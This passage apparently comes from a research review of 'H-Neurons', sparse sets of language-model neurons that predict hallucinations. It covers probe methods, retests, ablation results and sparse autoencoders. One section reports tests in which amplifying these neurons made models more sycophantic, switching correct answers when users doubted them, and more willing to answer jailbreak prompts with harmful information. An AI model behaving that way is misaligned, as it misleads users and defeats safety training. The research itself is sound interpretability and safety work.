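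The filter also keeps only questions that the model answers correctly ten times out of ten or always gets wrong. The training data probably covered the subjects of the first group well and those of the second less well, so the groups are likely to differ in how familiar their subjects are, as well as in whether the answers are true. Cheang and colleagues' experiments on associated and unassociated errors showed how well a probe can perform by detecting weak recall, and the filter does not prevent a sparse probe from selecting neurons that do the same. The always-wrong group also mixes different kinds of error, since it includes questions where the model repeats the same wrong answer ten times and questions where it makes ten different guesses.

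Gao and colleagues then had GPT-4o mark the tokens that state the answer, because Orgad and colleagues had found that the signal is strongest there. Including words such as "The answer is" would dilute it.

### Measuring what a neuron contributes

A feed-forward block's output is the sum of the outputs of its neurons. Each neuron multiplies its activation zⱼ by a fixed vector vⱼ, one column of the block's output matrix W₂. A neuron with a high activation but a very short vector adds little. Gao and colleagues therefore did not give the probe raw activations. They used a ratio called CETT:

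CETTⱼ = ‖zⱼvⱼ‖ / ‖Σₖ zₖvₖ‖

The numerator is the length of one neuron's output, and the denominator is the length of the whole block's output for the same token. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a vector of length 0.5 has an output of length 1. If the block's total output has length 20, the neuron's CETT is 0.05.

The name CETT, short for "cumulative errors of tail truncation", comes from research on reducing the computation needed to run models. In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a block's output is lost when the model skips all the neurons with weak outputs. In their version, the numerator is the length of the skipped neurons' combined output. Skipping about 70 per cent of the neurons in Llama-2-7B gave an average CETT of only 0.2. *H-Neurons* calculates the ratio for one neuron at a time, so it no longer involves accumulation or truncation.

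Gao and colleagues loosely describe the ratio as the fraction of the information flow that comes from a neuron. It isn't strictly a fraction, because the outputs are vectors and can cancel, which lets the ratio exceed 1. For example, if one neuron's output is 3 in some direction and another's is −2 in the same direction, the total is 1 and the two ratios are 3 and 2. The ratio also discards the sign of the activation, so a neuron that pushes one way on true answers and equally strongly the other way on false ones would look the same in both cases. It measures the size of a neuron's output but not how later layers use it.

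The choice of measure may matter little for detection. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared CETT with raw activations on medical questions, and the AUROCs were almost always within 0.003 of each other.

### Isolating false answers

For each response, Gao and colleagues averaged every neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens, so the 2,000 responses gave 4,000 training examples. They labelled an example 1 if it came from the answer tokens of a false response, and 0 if it came from the answer tokens of a true response or the other tokens of any response. These labels were meant to exclude neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact, and neurons related to grammar or fluency.

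The paper's equation for these labels contradicts its text by assigning 1 to the answer tokens of faithful responses and 0 to those of hallucinated ones. Another sentence in the methods also describes the neurons as more active on faithful outputs. Anyone who followed the equation literally would select neurons that mark true answers. But the notes Gao and colleagues published with their code agree with the text, as do their later experiments, so the equation is almost certainly a mistake.

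The labelling has a less obvious problem. A linear probe can combine positive and negative weights, which allows neurons that respond to any answer to return. Suppose that neuron A is active on every answer and neuron T only on true answers. Subtracting T from A gives a perfect detector:

| | False answer | True answer | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron T | 0 | 1 | 0 |
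| A − T | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A has a positive weight, so it counts as an H-Neuron, even though it is equally active on true and false answers. All the information about truth comes from T, which has a negative weight and so does not count. Real neurons are much less tidy, and nobody has shown that many H-Neurons are like A. But a positive weight in a probe with several neurons doesn't by itself show that a neuron is more active when the model hallucinates. Comparing each H-Neuron's average CETT on true and false answers would show whether it is.

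If the probe were trained only on answer tokens, neuron A would be much less useful to it. The code notes recommend this simpler comparison to anyone who only wants the most accurate detector.

### How many neurons remain

Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers with 10,240 feed-forward neurons each, or 348,160 in all, according to Cavus and colleagues. That is 87 times the number of training examples, so a probe without a penalty could easily memorise the examples. Gao and colleagues' probe for this model gave positive weights to 0.10 neurons per thousand, or about 35 neurons, an average of about one per layer. The share was below one per thousand in all six models.

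These small shares depend partly on λ, because a larger λ penalises weights more heavily and so leaves fewer neurons. Gao and colleagues tried a range of values and chose the one that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They included the second score to keep out neurons that the model needs for other purposes.

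This is a sensible way to find targets for an intervention, but it limits what the results can show. The number of H-Neurons reflects a compromise between detecting hallucinations and limiting the side effects of suppression, so it doesn't measure how concentrated the hallucination signal is. The researchers also picked λ partly to preserve performance on TriviaQA, so good performance there after suppression isn't independent evidence that H-Neurons are separate from the model's other abilities.

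Using an L2 penalty, which keeps all the neurons, typically improves accuracy by 1 to 3 per cent over the sparse probe, according to the code notes. The neurons that the sparse probe leaves out therefore carry some further information about hallucination. Still, the loss in accuracy is remarkably small, given that the sparse probe uses less than 0.1 per cent of its possible inputs.

### How well the selected neurons detect errors

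For the tests, Gao and colleagues sampled one response to each question, which is closer to ordinary use than the ten consistent responses they required for training. They balanced the test sets so that half the responses were hallucinated, and applied the probe only to the answer tokens. On TriviaQA, the probe for Gemma-3-27B was 83.6 per cent accurate, compared with 65.2 per cent for a classifier built on randomly chosen neurons.

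The gap of 18 percentage points shows that the selection matters. Random neurons still achieved about 45 per cent of the selected neurons' improvement over guessing, which would be right 50 per cent of the time on a balanced set. They could not do this if the signal were confined to a few neurons. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) supports this reading. It ranked neurons by a different method, at the last token of the prompt, and found that random sets were competitive with selected ones except when the sets were very small.

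Gao and colleagues also tested the probes trained on TriviaQA, without retraining, on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Cavus and colleagues put the paper's accuracy gaps at about 15 percentage points on TriviaQA, 15 on BioASQ and 11 on NQ-Open. The BioASQ result is evidence that the probes learned more than which trivia topics a model is bad at. But the questions in all three datasets require recalling short facts, and in earlier tests probes transferred best between tasks that require the same skill. The same transfer would therefore be expected even if the neurons registered only weak recall.

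The results are less consistent for questions about invented entities. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B was 43.1 per cent accurate on these, below the random baseline. One possible reason is that a sound response must admit that the entity is unknown or doesn't exist, and the training data contained no refusals from which the probe could learn this. The scores may also have shifted as a group relative to the fixed threshold. An AUROC for the same data would help to separate these explanations.

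In one test of Mistral-7B, random neurons reached an unusually high 80.9 per cent, which left the selected neurons little room to do better. The evidence for a small special set of neurons is therefore stronger in some models and datasets than in others, and the 18-point gap for Gemma-3-27B is among the stronger results.

A comparison with random neurons tests whether the choice of neurons matters, but it can't show what the selected neurons detect. Like other closed-book probes, H-Neurons could score well by detecting how hard the question is. Researchers could compare them with a classifier that reads only the question, like the one Seo and colleagues used, or test them on true and false answers to the same question. Either test would show whether H-Neurons detect anything beyond the question's difficulty.

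### Turning the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues did not stop at prediction. To find out what H-Neurons do, they multiplied each one's activation by a factor α while the model was generating text:

zⱼ ← α zⱼ, with α between 0 and 3

An α of 0 switches the neuron off, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 3 triples its output. They showed that the neuron's CETT, its share of its own block's output, rises almost in proportion to α. For example, if a neuron accounts for 1 per cent of the length of the block's output vector, tripling it changes that length by at most 2 per cent, so its CETT rises to between 2.9 and 3.1 per cent.

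They expected the neurons to drive what they call over-compliance, a tendency broader than factual error, in which a model gives users what they ask for at the expense of truth, safety or integrity. On this account, a model that doesn't know an answer invents one because it tends to satisfy requests. They ran four tests, none of which measures ordinary factual error.

| Test | What the model faces | What counts as compliance |
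|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | A question with a false premise | Answering without correcting the premise |
| FaithEval | A passage containing made-up facts | Answering according to the passage |
| Sycophancy | A user who doubts its correct answer | Switching to a wrong answer |
| Jailbreak | A harmful request in a prompt designed to get past safety training | Giving harmful information |

In general, amplifying the neurons made the models comply more on these tests, and suppressing them made the models comply less. The jailbreak test, which used 390 forbidden questions from 13 areas, produced perhaps the most surprising results, because Gao and colleagues had selected the neurons using only trivia questions. A neuron that merely responded to obscure subjects would have no obvious connection with harmful requests.

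The link to hallucination is less direct than the name H-Neurons suggests. Vankadaru and colleagues point out that the paper's strongest causal result concerns over-compliance, not factual hallucination. To show that the neurons cause fabrication, an experiment would have to show that suppressing these neurons leads the model to invent fewer answers, without simply making it decline more questions it could have answered correctly.

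FaithEval is also hard to group with the other three tests, because a model that answers from the supplied passage, even when the passage is wrong, does what grounded generation requires. If H-Neurons make a model follow its source more closely, suppressing them could reduce fabrications in closed-book answering but increase them in summaries.

General damage to the model could also explain some of the results. Tripling the output of neurons across many layers could make a model worse at everything, including noticing false premises and keeping correct answers. The sycophancy test counts only changes from right to wrong, so a damaged model that switched answers at random would also seem more compliant. This explanation fits the jailbreak test less well, because a badly damaged model should be worse at giving usable harmful advice, and it doesn't explain why suppressing the neurons reduces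 compliance. A good check is to scale the same number of random neurons in the same layers and see whether the effects disappear. Cavus and colleagues added this control in their retest, and *Truth Neurons* (2025), which looks for neurons associated with truthful answers, also compares suppressing its selected neurons with suppressing random ones.

If the over-compliance account is right, a successful probe on these neurons would be detecting a pressure to produce an answer, which contributes to fabrication. The model need not represent anywhere that the answer is false. The scaling experiments show that these neurons affect the model's output, but not that they encode whether its answers are true.

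Gao and colleagues conclude that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control, because reducing hallucinations has to be balanced against keeping the model helpful. They call for more refined interventions.

### Signs of the neurons before instruction tuning

Companies first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then train this base model further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. The second stage may cause over-compliance because it rewards helpful replies. Gao and colleagues tested this by examining the base models.

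They applied the probes they had trained on the finished assistants to the corresponding base models, without retraining the probes. Base models continue text instead of answering questions, so the researchers ended each prompt with "Answer:" and stopped the output at the end of the line. They also switched from accuracy to AUROC, because the assistants' further training shifts activations up or down and makes the old threshold unreliable. AUROC was well above 0.5 for all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and exceeded 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA.

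This is good evidence that a base model already contains a signal that the same probe can read. It doesn't show that H-Neurons are special in the base model, because the comparison is with guessing. Random neurons beat guessing comfortably in the finished models and might do so in the base models too.

The second test looked at how much the further training had altered each neuron. For the weights that feed into a neuron and those that carry its output, Gao and colleagues calculated

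change = 1 − cos(weights before, weights after)

They put the two figures on a common scale, averaged them, and ranked all the neurons in the model from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least). Neurons picked at random would have an average rank of 0.5. The H-Neurons of Mistral-Small averaged about 0.97, so they were among the most stable in the model. In the Gemma and Llama models, the averages were above 0.58. Gao and colleagues report that the difference from chance is statistically significant, but an average just above 0.58 is only modestly higher than chance.

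Stable weights are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a neuron can keep its weights and still acquire a new role. Its activation depends on the hidden state it receives, which further training can change by altering earlier layers. Training can also change how later layers use the neuron's output.

Gao and colleagues attribute the neurons to next-token prediction, which rewards a fluent continuation whether or not it is true, so a model that lacks the relevant fact learns to supply something plausible. Kalai and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that pre-training produces such errors. This explanation fits the base-model results better than over-compliance in the usual sense, since a base model has not yet learned to follow a user's instructions. The model may first develop a general tendency to complete text, which instruction tuning then directs towards the user's requests.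 Scaling the same neurons in a base model and checking whether it fabricates more answers would test this idea directly.

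## Retests of the selected neurons

A successful sparse probe shows that a few neurons are enough to predict errors. The claims that the signal is located in those neurons and that they control whether the model hallucinates each need separate evidence. In 2026, several groups retested H-Neurons or ran similar searches, and they found very different levels of support for detection, localisation and control.

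### How the penalty chooses between near-copies

A small numerical example shows how chance can decide which of two similar neurons an L1 probe keeps.

Suppose neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and each has a true correlation of 0.5 with the hallucination label. In one sample the measured correlations with the label happen to be 0.52 for A and 0.48 for B. In a second sample they are the other way round. For a linear fit to standardised activations with λ = 0.3, the first sample gives A a weight of 0.52 − 0.30 = 0.22. With A in use, the benefit of adding B is

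g = 0.48 − 0.9 × 0.22 = 0.28,

which is less than λ, so B's weight stays at zero. An L2 penalty of similar strength keeps both neurons.

| | A, L1 | B, L1 | A, L2 | B, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 0.22 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Second sample | 0 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The two L1 probes make very similar predictions but share no neurons. Anyone who ran only the first probe would report A as a hallucination neuron and overlook B.

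### Detection with two to nine neurons

Cavus and colleagues looked for this problem in Gemma 3 4B, one of the six models in the original study, and in MedGemma 4B, a version of it fine-tuned for medicine. They kept the rule that a model must get a question right all ten times or wrong all ten times, but changed other parts of the method. They trained a separate probe on each dataset and fixed the penalty in advance. They counted refusals as wrong answers, whereas Gao and colleagues had left them out. They also counted every neuron with a non-zero weight, positive or negative.

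| Dataset | Neurons, Gemma | AUROC, Gemma | Neurons, MedGemma | AUROC, MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 4 | 0.735 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 7 | 0.955 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 2 | 0.612 |

Fewer than ten of the 348,160 neurons are enough to detect errors well on two datasets and weakly on the third. This is good evidence for the detection claim.

Cavus and colleagues also say that their gaps on TriviaQA and BioASQ are larger than the original ones, but the two sets of gaps measure different things. Their gap is AUROC minus 0.5, where 0.5 is the score for guessing. The original gap is the accuracy of the selected neurons minus that of random neurons, which do better than guessing. Cavus and colleagues attribute the original figures to a different model family, but the figures exactly match the original results for Gemma-3-4B.

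A fairer comparison uses balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on hallucinated and on sound responses, because half the responses in the original test sets were hallucinated. Gao and colleagues trained only on TriviaQA, so their results are best compared with those of the TriviaQA probe.

| Test data | Original probe, about 35 neurons | Retest probe, 9 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 71.2% |
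| BioASQ | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 65.3% |

The retest used about a quarter as many neurons as the original experiment. It did slightly worse on two datasets and better on one, which replicates the original result but doesn't improve on it overall.

The AUROC of 0.974 on BioASQ deserves some suspicion. A probe trained on BioASQ scores only 0.626 on TriviaQA and 0.646 on NQ-Open, while the TriviaQA probe does better on BioASQ (0.868) than on TriviaQA itself. BioASQ responses therefore seem unusually easy to separate under this labelling. The labelling rule looks for the wording of the answer key in the response. If the key contains a long technical phrase, the model may fail all ten times whether or not it has the fact, and a probe could do well by recognising such questions. Refusals could have a similar effect.

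### Close substitutes and changing selections

To see whether the selected neurons had near-copies, Cavus and colleagues correlated each one with every neuron the probe had left out. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one of them. Each selected neuron's strongest correlation was between 0.61 and 0.97 in absolute value. Two neurons correlated at 0.97 are practically interchangeable, but at 0.7 they share only about half their variance, which makes them weak substitutes. A comparison with randomly chosen neurons would also help. If most of those have similarly close matches, the result describes the model's neurons in general and not H-Neurons in particular.

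The next check was to repeat the selection on five random resamples of the training data. Cavus and colleagues compared the resulting sets with the Jaccard index:

J = (neurons in both sets) / (neurons in either set)

The averages were 0.47 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on BioASQ and 0.45 on NQ-Open. At 0.47, two sets of ten neurons share about six. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) repeated the selection with different random seeds in five other models and found almost the same average, 0.467.

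This much overlap is far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of ten would almost never share even one neuron. Resampling also exaggerates the instability a little, because each resample leaves out about 37 per cent of the examples. But on TriviaQA and NQ-Open more than a third of the selected neurons change from one run to the next, so a single run doesn't reliably show which neurons matter. The index is also hard to interpret without the size of the sets. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), which looked for neurons that mark machine-written text, found a perfect overlap of 1 with 500 training texts and a strong penalty, because every run selected no neurons.

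Cavus and colleagues then trained a probe with an L2 penalty and took its highest-weighted neurons, as many as the L1 probe selected. The two selections shared only one of ten neurons on TriviaQA, two of eight on BioASQ and none of four on NQ-Open. Correlated neurons would produce this pattern, because an L2 penalty spreads weight across a correlated group. A neuron with fifty near-copies gets a small share and may rank below a less informative neuron that has no copies.

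No neuron was selected for all three datasets. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Four is far more than chance would produce. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was also in MedGemma's BioASQ set. Cavus and colleagues propose testing that neuron on its own, though it too may merely represent a group of neurons.

A probe trained on NQ-Open transferred to BioASQ with an AUROC of 0.809, although separate searches on the two datasets had selected entirely different neurons. The information must therefore be available in more neurons than either search selected. This rules out the strong form of localisation, in which only the selected neurons carry the signal. A weaker form is still possible, in which the signal is concentrated in certain groups of related neurons and each search selects a few neurons from those groups.

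### When random neurons do as well

Another test of localisation is to compare selected neurons with random sets of the same size, across sizes from very small to very large. Vankadaru and colleagues did this with three medical language models and the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B, using about 21,000 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions per model. They ranked the neurons of one layer by how well each alone separated wrong answers from right ones. The probes read the neurons around the point where the prompt ends and the answer begins.

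Selected neurons outperformed random ones only in sets smaller than about 50, and random sets had caught up by about 300. Performance peaked between roughly 300 and 750 neurons and then declined, presumably because a probe with more inputs overfits more easily. In every model, 500 random neurons did better than the whole layer.

These scores pool four datasets with very different error rates. BioMistral got 61 per cent of one set of exam questions wrong but only 4.5 per cent of a set about research abstracts. A detector could raise its score by recognising which dataset a question comes from. The second column below shows the score, calculated from the published error counts, of a hypothetical detector that ranks each question solely by its dataset's error rate. All figures are AUROC.

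| Model | Dataset identity only | Whole layer | 500 random neurons | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, recognising the dataset would be almost enough to match the probe's performance. This also weakens the evidence that the hallucination signal is widely distributed. A question's format probably affects many neurons, so several hundred random ones could easily identify the dataset even if few of them carried information about errors. Llama-3.1 provides more convincing evidence of a distributed signal, because its probe does much better than predictions based on the dataset alone, and random neurons still match the selected ones.

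The same confound may explain another result. In the medical models, the single direction along which activations vary most gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.77. The questions came from four datasets, so this direction may well reflect which dataset a question comes from. Vankadaru and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that the hallucination signal is simple and low-dimensional.

Scores within one dataset avoid this problem. The next table gives the AUROC of detectors trained on the dataset in each row and tested on the dataset in each column. MedMCQA and MedQA contain medical exam questions. The two PubMedQA sets contain questions about research abstracts, one generated automatically and the other labelled by experts. Each cell lists the AUROCs for BioMistral, Meditron, PMC-LLaMA and Llama-3.1, in that order.

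| Trained on | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA, artificial | PubMedQA, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | .72 / .61 / .60 / .86 | .61 / .51 / .49 / .76 | .63 / .70 / .55 / .86 | .49 / .50 / .54 / .63 |
| MedQA | .65 / .53 / .47 / .82 | .66 / .58 / .59 / .79 | .77 / .50 / .41 / .70 | .55 / .50 / .45 / .61 |
| PubMedQA, artificial | .50 / .52 / .51 / .59 | .47 / .51 / .51 / .59 | .95 / .94 / .78 / .97 | .74 / .73 / .56 / .71 |
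| PubMedQA, expert | .54 / .51 / .50 / .56 | .49 / .49 / .50 / .54 | .76 / .82 / .57 / .90 | .87 / .85 / .72 / .83 |

Detectors for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA score only about 0.6 on exam questions even when trained on the same exam, well below their pooled scores. In all three medical models, detectors trained on research questions score close to chance on exams. Llama-3.1's detectors again do best, scoring 0.76 and 0.82 between the two exams.

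Derogar Odolou and colleagues made a similar comparison on free-form factual questions, where the mix of datasets is not an issue. Their score for a neuron, called NeuroActiSep, is

R = |mean δ on hallucinated answers − mean δ on true answers| × ‖v‖.

Here v is the vector that the neuron adds to the hidden state. The neuron's gate value is one of its two inputs, and δ is the neuron's activation minus the gate value before the function f transforms it. They measured δ at the last token of the prompt, ranked the neurons on one set of facts, and then used the chosen neurons to train probes on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

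When the selected set had as many neurons as the hidden state has entries (about 1 per cent of all neurons), it performed about as well as the final hidden state. On TriviaQA, linear probes had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.80 on the neurons and 0.72 to 0.76 on the hidden state, depending on the model. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks brought both ranges up to 0.82 to 0.84. So a probe can predict an error from neurons before the answer begins, though at that position it can rely on the question's difficulty.

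At this size, random sets of neurons scored slightly higher than the selected sets on the facts used for the ranking, averaging 0.829, 0.753 and 0.768 in the three models, compared with 0.825, 0.738 and 0.753. But the neurons at the bottom of the ranking scored only between 0.51 and 0.52. The signal is therefore spread over many neurons but not all of them, and a large random sample includes enough of the informative ones to match the selected sets.

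Selecting neurons helped when the sets were small. On TriviaQA, a linear probe on 16 selected neurons did better than one on the whole final hidden state. In all three models, selected sets of 4 to 256 neurons did better than the average of 250 random sets drawn from the same layers. On TruthfulQA, the advantage ended at 64 neurons for Mistral and 128 for Llama, and there was none for Qwen.

Both studies score each neuron separately, which puts large selections at a disadvantage because near-copies of the best neuron all rank highly but add little to one another. An L1 penalty tends to avoid such duplicates, so random sets may need to be larger to match H-Neurons. In the original study, detection using the roughly 160 neurons selected in Mistral-7B was 78.4 per cent accurate on TriviaQA, compared with 61.7 per cent using random neurons, a wide gap for a set of that size. Vankadaru and colleagues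 also drew their random neurons from the layer that worked best for detection, which gave them an advantage over neurons drawn from the whole model.

This redundancy also appears in tasks other than hallucination detection. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that about ten selected units can distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, that small random sets also work, and that selection helps more as the sets get smaller. Small sets that predict well seem to be common in these models, so finding one is weak evidence that the model has a dedicated mechanism.

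### From trivia to law, morals and code

Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether sparse probes transfer between very different tasks. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of six domains, trained an L1 probe on each domain and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. These are the averages over the five models:

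| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Legal | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Financial | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Moral | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

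They conclude that different domains involve different hallucination neurons and warn against expecting a universal detector. The warning is sound for practical purposes, since a probe trained on trivia is nearly useless on most of these tasks.

The results are weaker evidence about fabrication, because only the general questions, from TriviaQA, ask for a fact in free text. The financial task asks for the sentiment of a sentence, the moral task asks whether an action is acceptable, and the code task asks whether a function has a security flaw. The legal and science questions are multiple choice. In these other tasks, a wrong choice counts as a hallucination even though the model has invented nothing. When there are only two choices, a model that guesses is right half the time, which makes the hallucination labels noisy and may help explain the 0.59 for code.

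Some transfers were far below chance. In one model, a probe trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence that neurons predicting errors in one domain predict correct answers in another. A simpler possible explanation is that the model says "yes" too often about code and "no" too often about morals. A neuron that is active before "yes" would then predict errors on code and correct answers on moral questions, for reasons unrelated to hallucination.

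The test sets were also small, with between 26 and 264 examples. Llama's probe for general questions scored 0.876 on the 26 moral examples, higher than the 0.805 it scored on its own domain, which shows how unreliable individual scores are. The averages are steadier. The one clear case of transfer, between law and science, fits the earlier evidence that probes carry over between tasks that need similar skills, but it could also reflect the multiple-choice format that the two domains share.

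Poor transfer doesn't by itself show that the domains use different neurons. Dense probes also often fail to transfer, and Cavus and colleagues' probes transferred between datasets that shared no selected neurons. Their transfer scores on closed-book factual questions ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. Sparse probes therefore still work on a new dataset when the task stays the same, but mostly fail when the task changes.

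Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had Qwen2.5-32B write academic references from memory and trained linear probes on its hidden states to detect errors in each field, such as the title, authors or year. Even within this one task, the probes transferred poorly between fields, scoring 0.81 to 0.92 on their own field and 0.46 to 0.59 on the others.

### Switching the neurons off

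The claim that the neurons control hallucination has held up worst. When Cavus and colleagues set the activations of Gemma's nine TriviaQA neurons to zero, the share of correct answers fell from 0.496 to 0.472. They present this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But if the neurons caused hallucination, accuracy should have risen or at least stayed the same.

Suppressing the neurons may have lowered accuracy for several reasons. The set includes any neuron with a non-zero weight, so some of the nine may be active on correct answers, and switching those off could do harm. The neurons may also promote answering in general, in line with the over-compliance account, in which case suppressing them would lead to more refusals, which are labelled as errors. Or the intervention may have slightly damaged the model. Doubling the activations also lowered accuracy, to 0.490, which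 fits damage better than the idea that these neurons control truthfulness.

The effect is also hard to distinguish from that of suppressing random neurons. Accuracy with random neurons from the same layers suppressed was 0.482, a difference of 0.010, or five questions in 500, from the result for the selected neurons. The reported p-value, below 0.001, comes from comparing the suppressed model with the unmodified one, so it does not show that the selected neurons matter more than random ones. In MedGemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on BioASQ from 0.486 to 0.477, while suppressing random neurons gave 0.504.

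Vankadaru and colleagues compared targeted changes with control changes on the same questions, which is the more relevant comparison. They changed the activations of the top-ranked neurons, and also shifted the whole layer along a direction that separated wrong from right answers. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Changing the selected neurons altered the outcome by 0.012 on average and changing random neurons altered it by 0.008, a difference of 0.004 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). Stronger interventions did not make the model more accurate.

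Some of these tests had too few errors to detect much. They used a fifth of the data, and Llama-3.1 made only 89 errors on the whole artificial PubMedQA set, which leaves about 18 for the test. The numbers are far larger for the exam questions, with about 2,000 MedQA questions per model, so the lack of an effect there is informative. But that result covers only changes to a single layer, whereas Gao and colleagues scaled neurons throughout the model.

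Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled neurons across the model, by factors from 0 to 3. They tested three models with 200 questions per domain. Setting the neurons to zero raised the error rate by 0.2 percentage points, and tripling them lowered it by 0.06 points, but neither change was distinguishable from no effect. They conclude that the neurons indicate hallucination but can't be used to change it.

The main evidence for control comes from the study of citations. Chen and colleagues combined the L1 penalty with a small L2 penalty, which makes the probe more likely to keep correlated neurons together. They repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60 per cent of the runs and had positive weights. This left between 30 and 224 of the 1.77 million neurons for each field. The table shows, for each field, the percentage of correct entries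 when they switched off that field's neurons.

| Field | Unmodified | Field's neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| DOI (the reference's identifier) | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

Accuracy on titles and authors rose by more than 6 points when the selected neurons were switched off, as expected if those neurons control fabrication. But each condition covered only about 100 references, so the gain amounts to six or seven titles. Switching off the selected neurons gave better results than switching off random ones in four of the five fields (p = 0.062). Much of that advantage arises because switching off random neurons reduced accuracy. It lowered title accuracy by 16 points, which is odd for so few neurons. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold reduced correct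 titles to 4.7 per cent, but it also ruined the other fields, and random neurons were not amplified for comparison.

The results may differ from those of the other studies because the neurons were selected more carefully, the model was larger or the task was different. A reference has separate fields with a strict format, and the neurons for one field may affect a title more directly than trivia neurons affect an arbitrary answer. A larger sample would show whether the gains are real.

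These experiments all measured whether answers were correct, so their null results don't contradict Gao and colleagues' causal results, which concern over-compliance. The same neurons might make a model more compliant but have little effect on its factual errors, because scaling neurons cannot supply a fact the model lacks. At most, the model can decline to answer, and a test that scores refusals as errors would miss that improvement.

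## Features found by sparse autoencoders

A hallucination signal is hard to locate in individual neurons, because one neuron often responds to several concepts and many neurons carry nearly the same information. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. A probe can take these features as input instead of the neurons or the hidden state.

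"Sparse" means something different for autoencoders than for probes. A sparse probe, such as the one that selects H-Neurons, reads the same few neurons for every input. In a sparse autoencoder, only a few features are active on any one token, but different tokens activate different features. A probe could read all of the autoencoder's features, although most researchers select a small number.

### Rewriting a hidden state

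Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used autoencoders that work in two steps. The encoder computes an activation for every feature from the hidden state x, and the decoder rebuilds the hidden state from those activations:

a = JumpReLU(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = aW_dec + b_dec

JumpReLU sets an activation to zero if it falls below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a constant plus the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises

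‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₀

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error and ‖a‖₀ is the number of active features. Raising λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B that turns each hidden state of 3,584 numbers into activations for 131,072 features, of which about 30 are active at a time.

A model has a fixed number of neurons, so unrelated concepts may have to share one. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can be many times larger, which leaves room for a separate feature for each concept. The autoencoder also learns from ordinary text without hallucination labels, so its features can't overfit to the quirks of a hallucination dataset. But a researcher who searches 131,072 features for one that matches a label can still find a match by chance, and has to confirm it on new data.

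A sparse autoencoder computes its features from the hidden state alone, so they can't contain any information about hallucination that the hidden state lacks. They may contain less, because the autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state imperfectly. A probe on features can therefore beat a probe on hidden states only if the features make the same information easier to learn from a limited number of examples.

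### Known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that indicate whether a model recognises a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2 models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

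They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's score for detecting unknown entities is

s = (share of unknown entities on which it is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active).

The score for known entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. To find general features, the researchers chose the feature whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest. For example, they would choose a feature that scored 0.4 on every type over one that scored 0.8 on players but 0.1 on songs. They also excluded features active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens.

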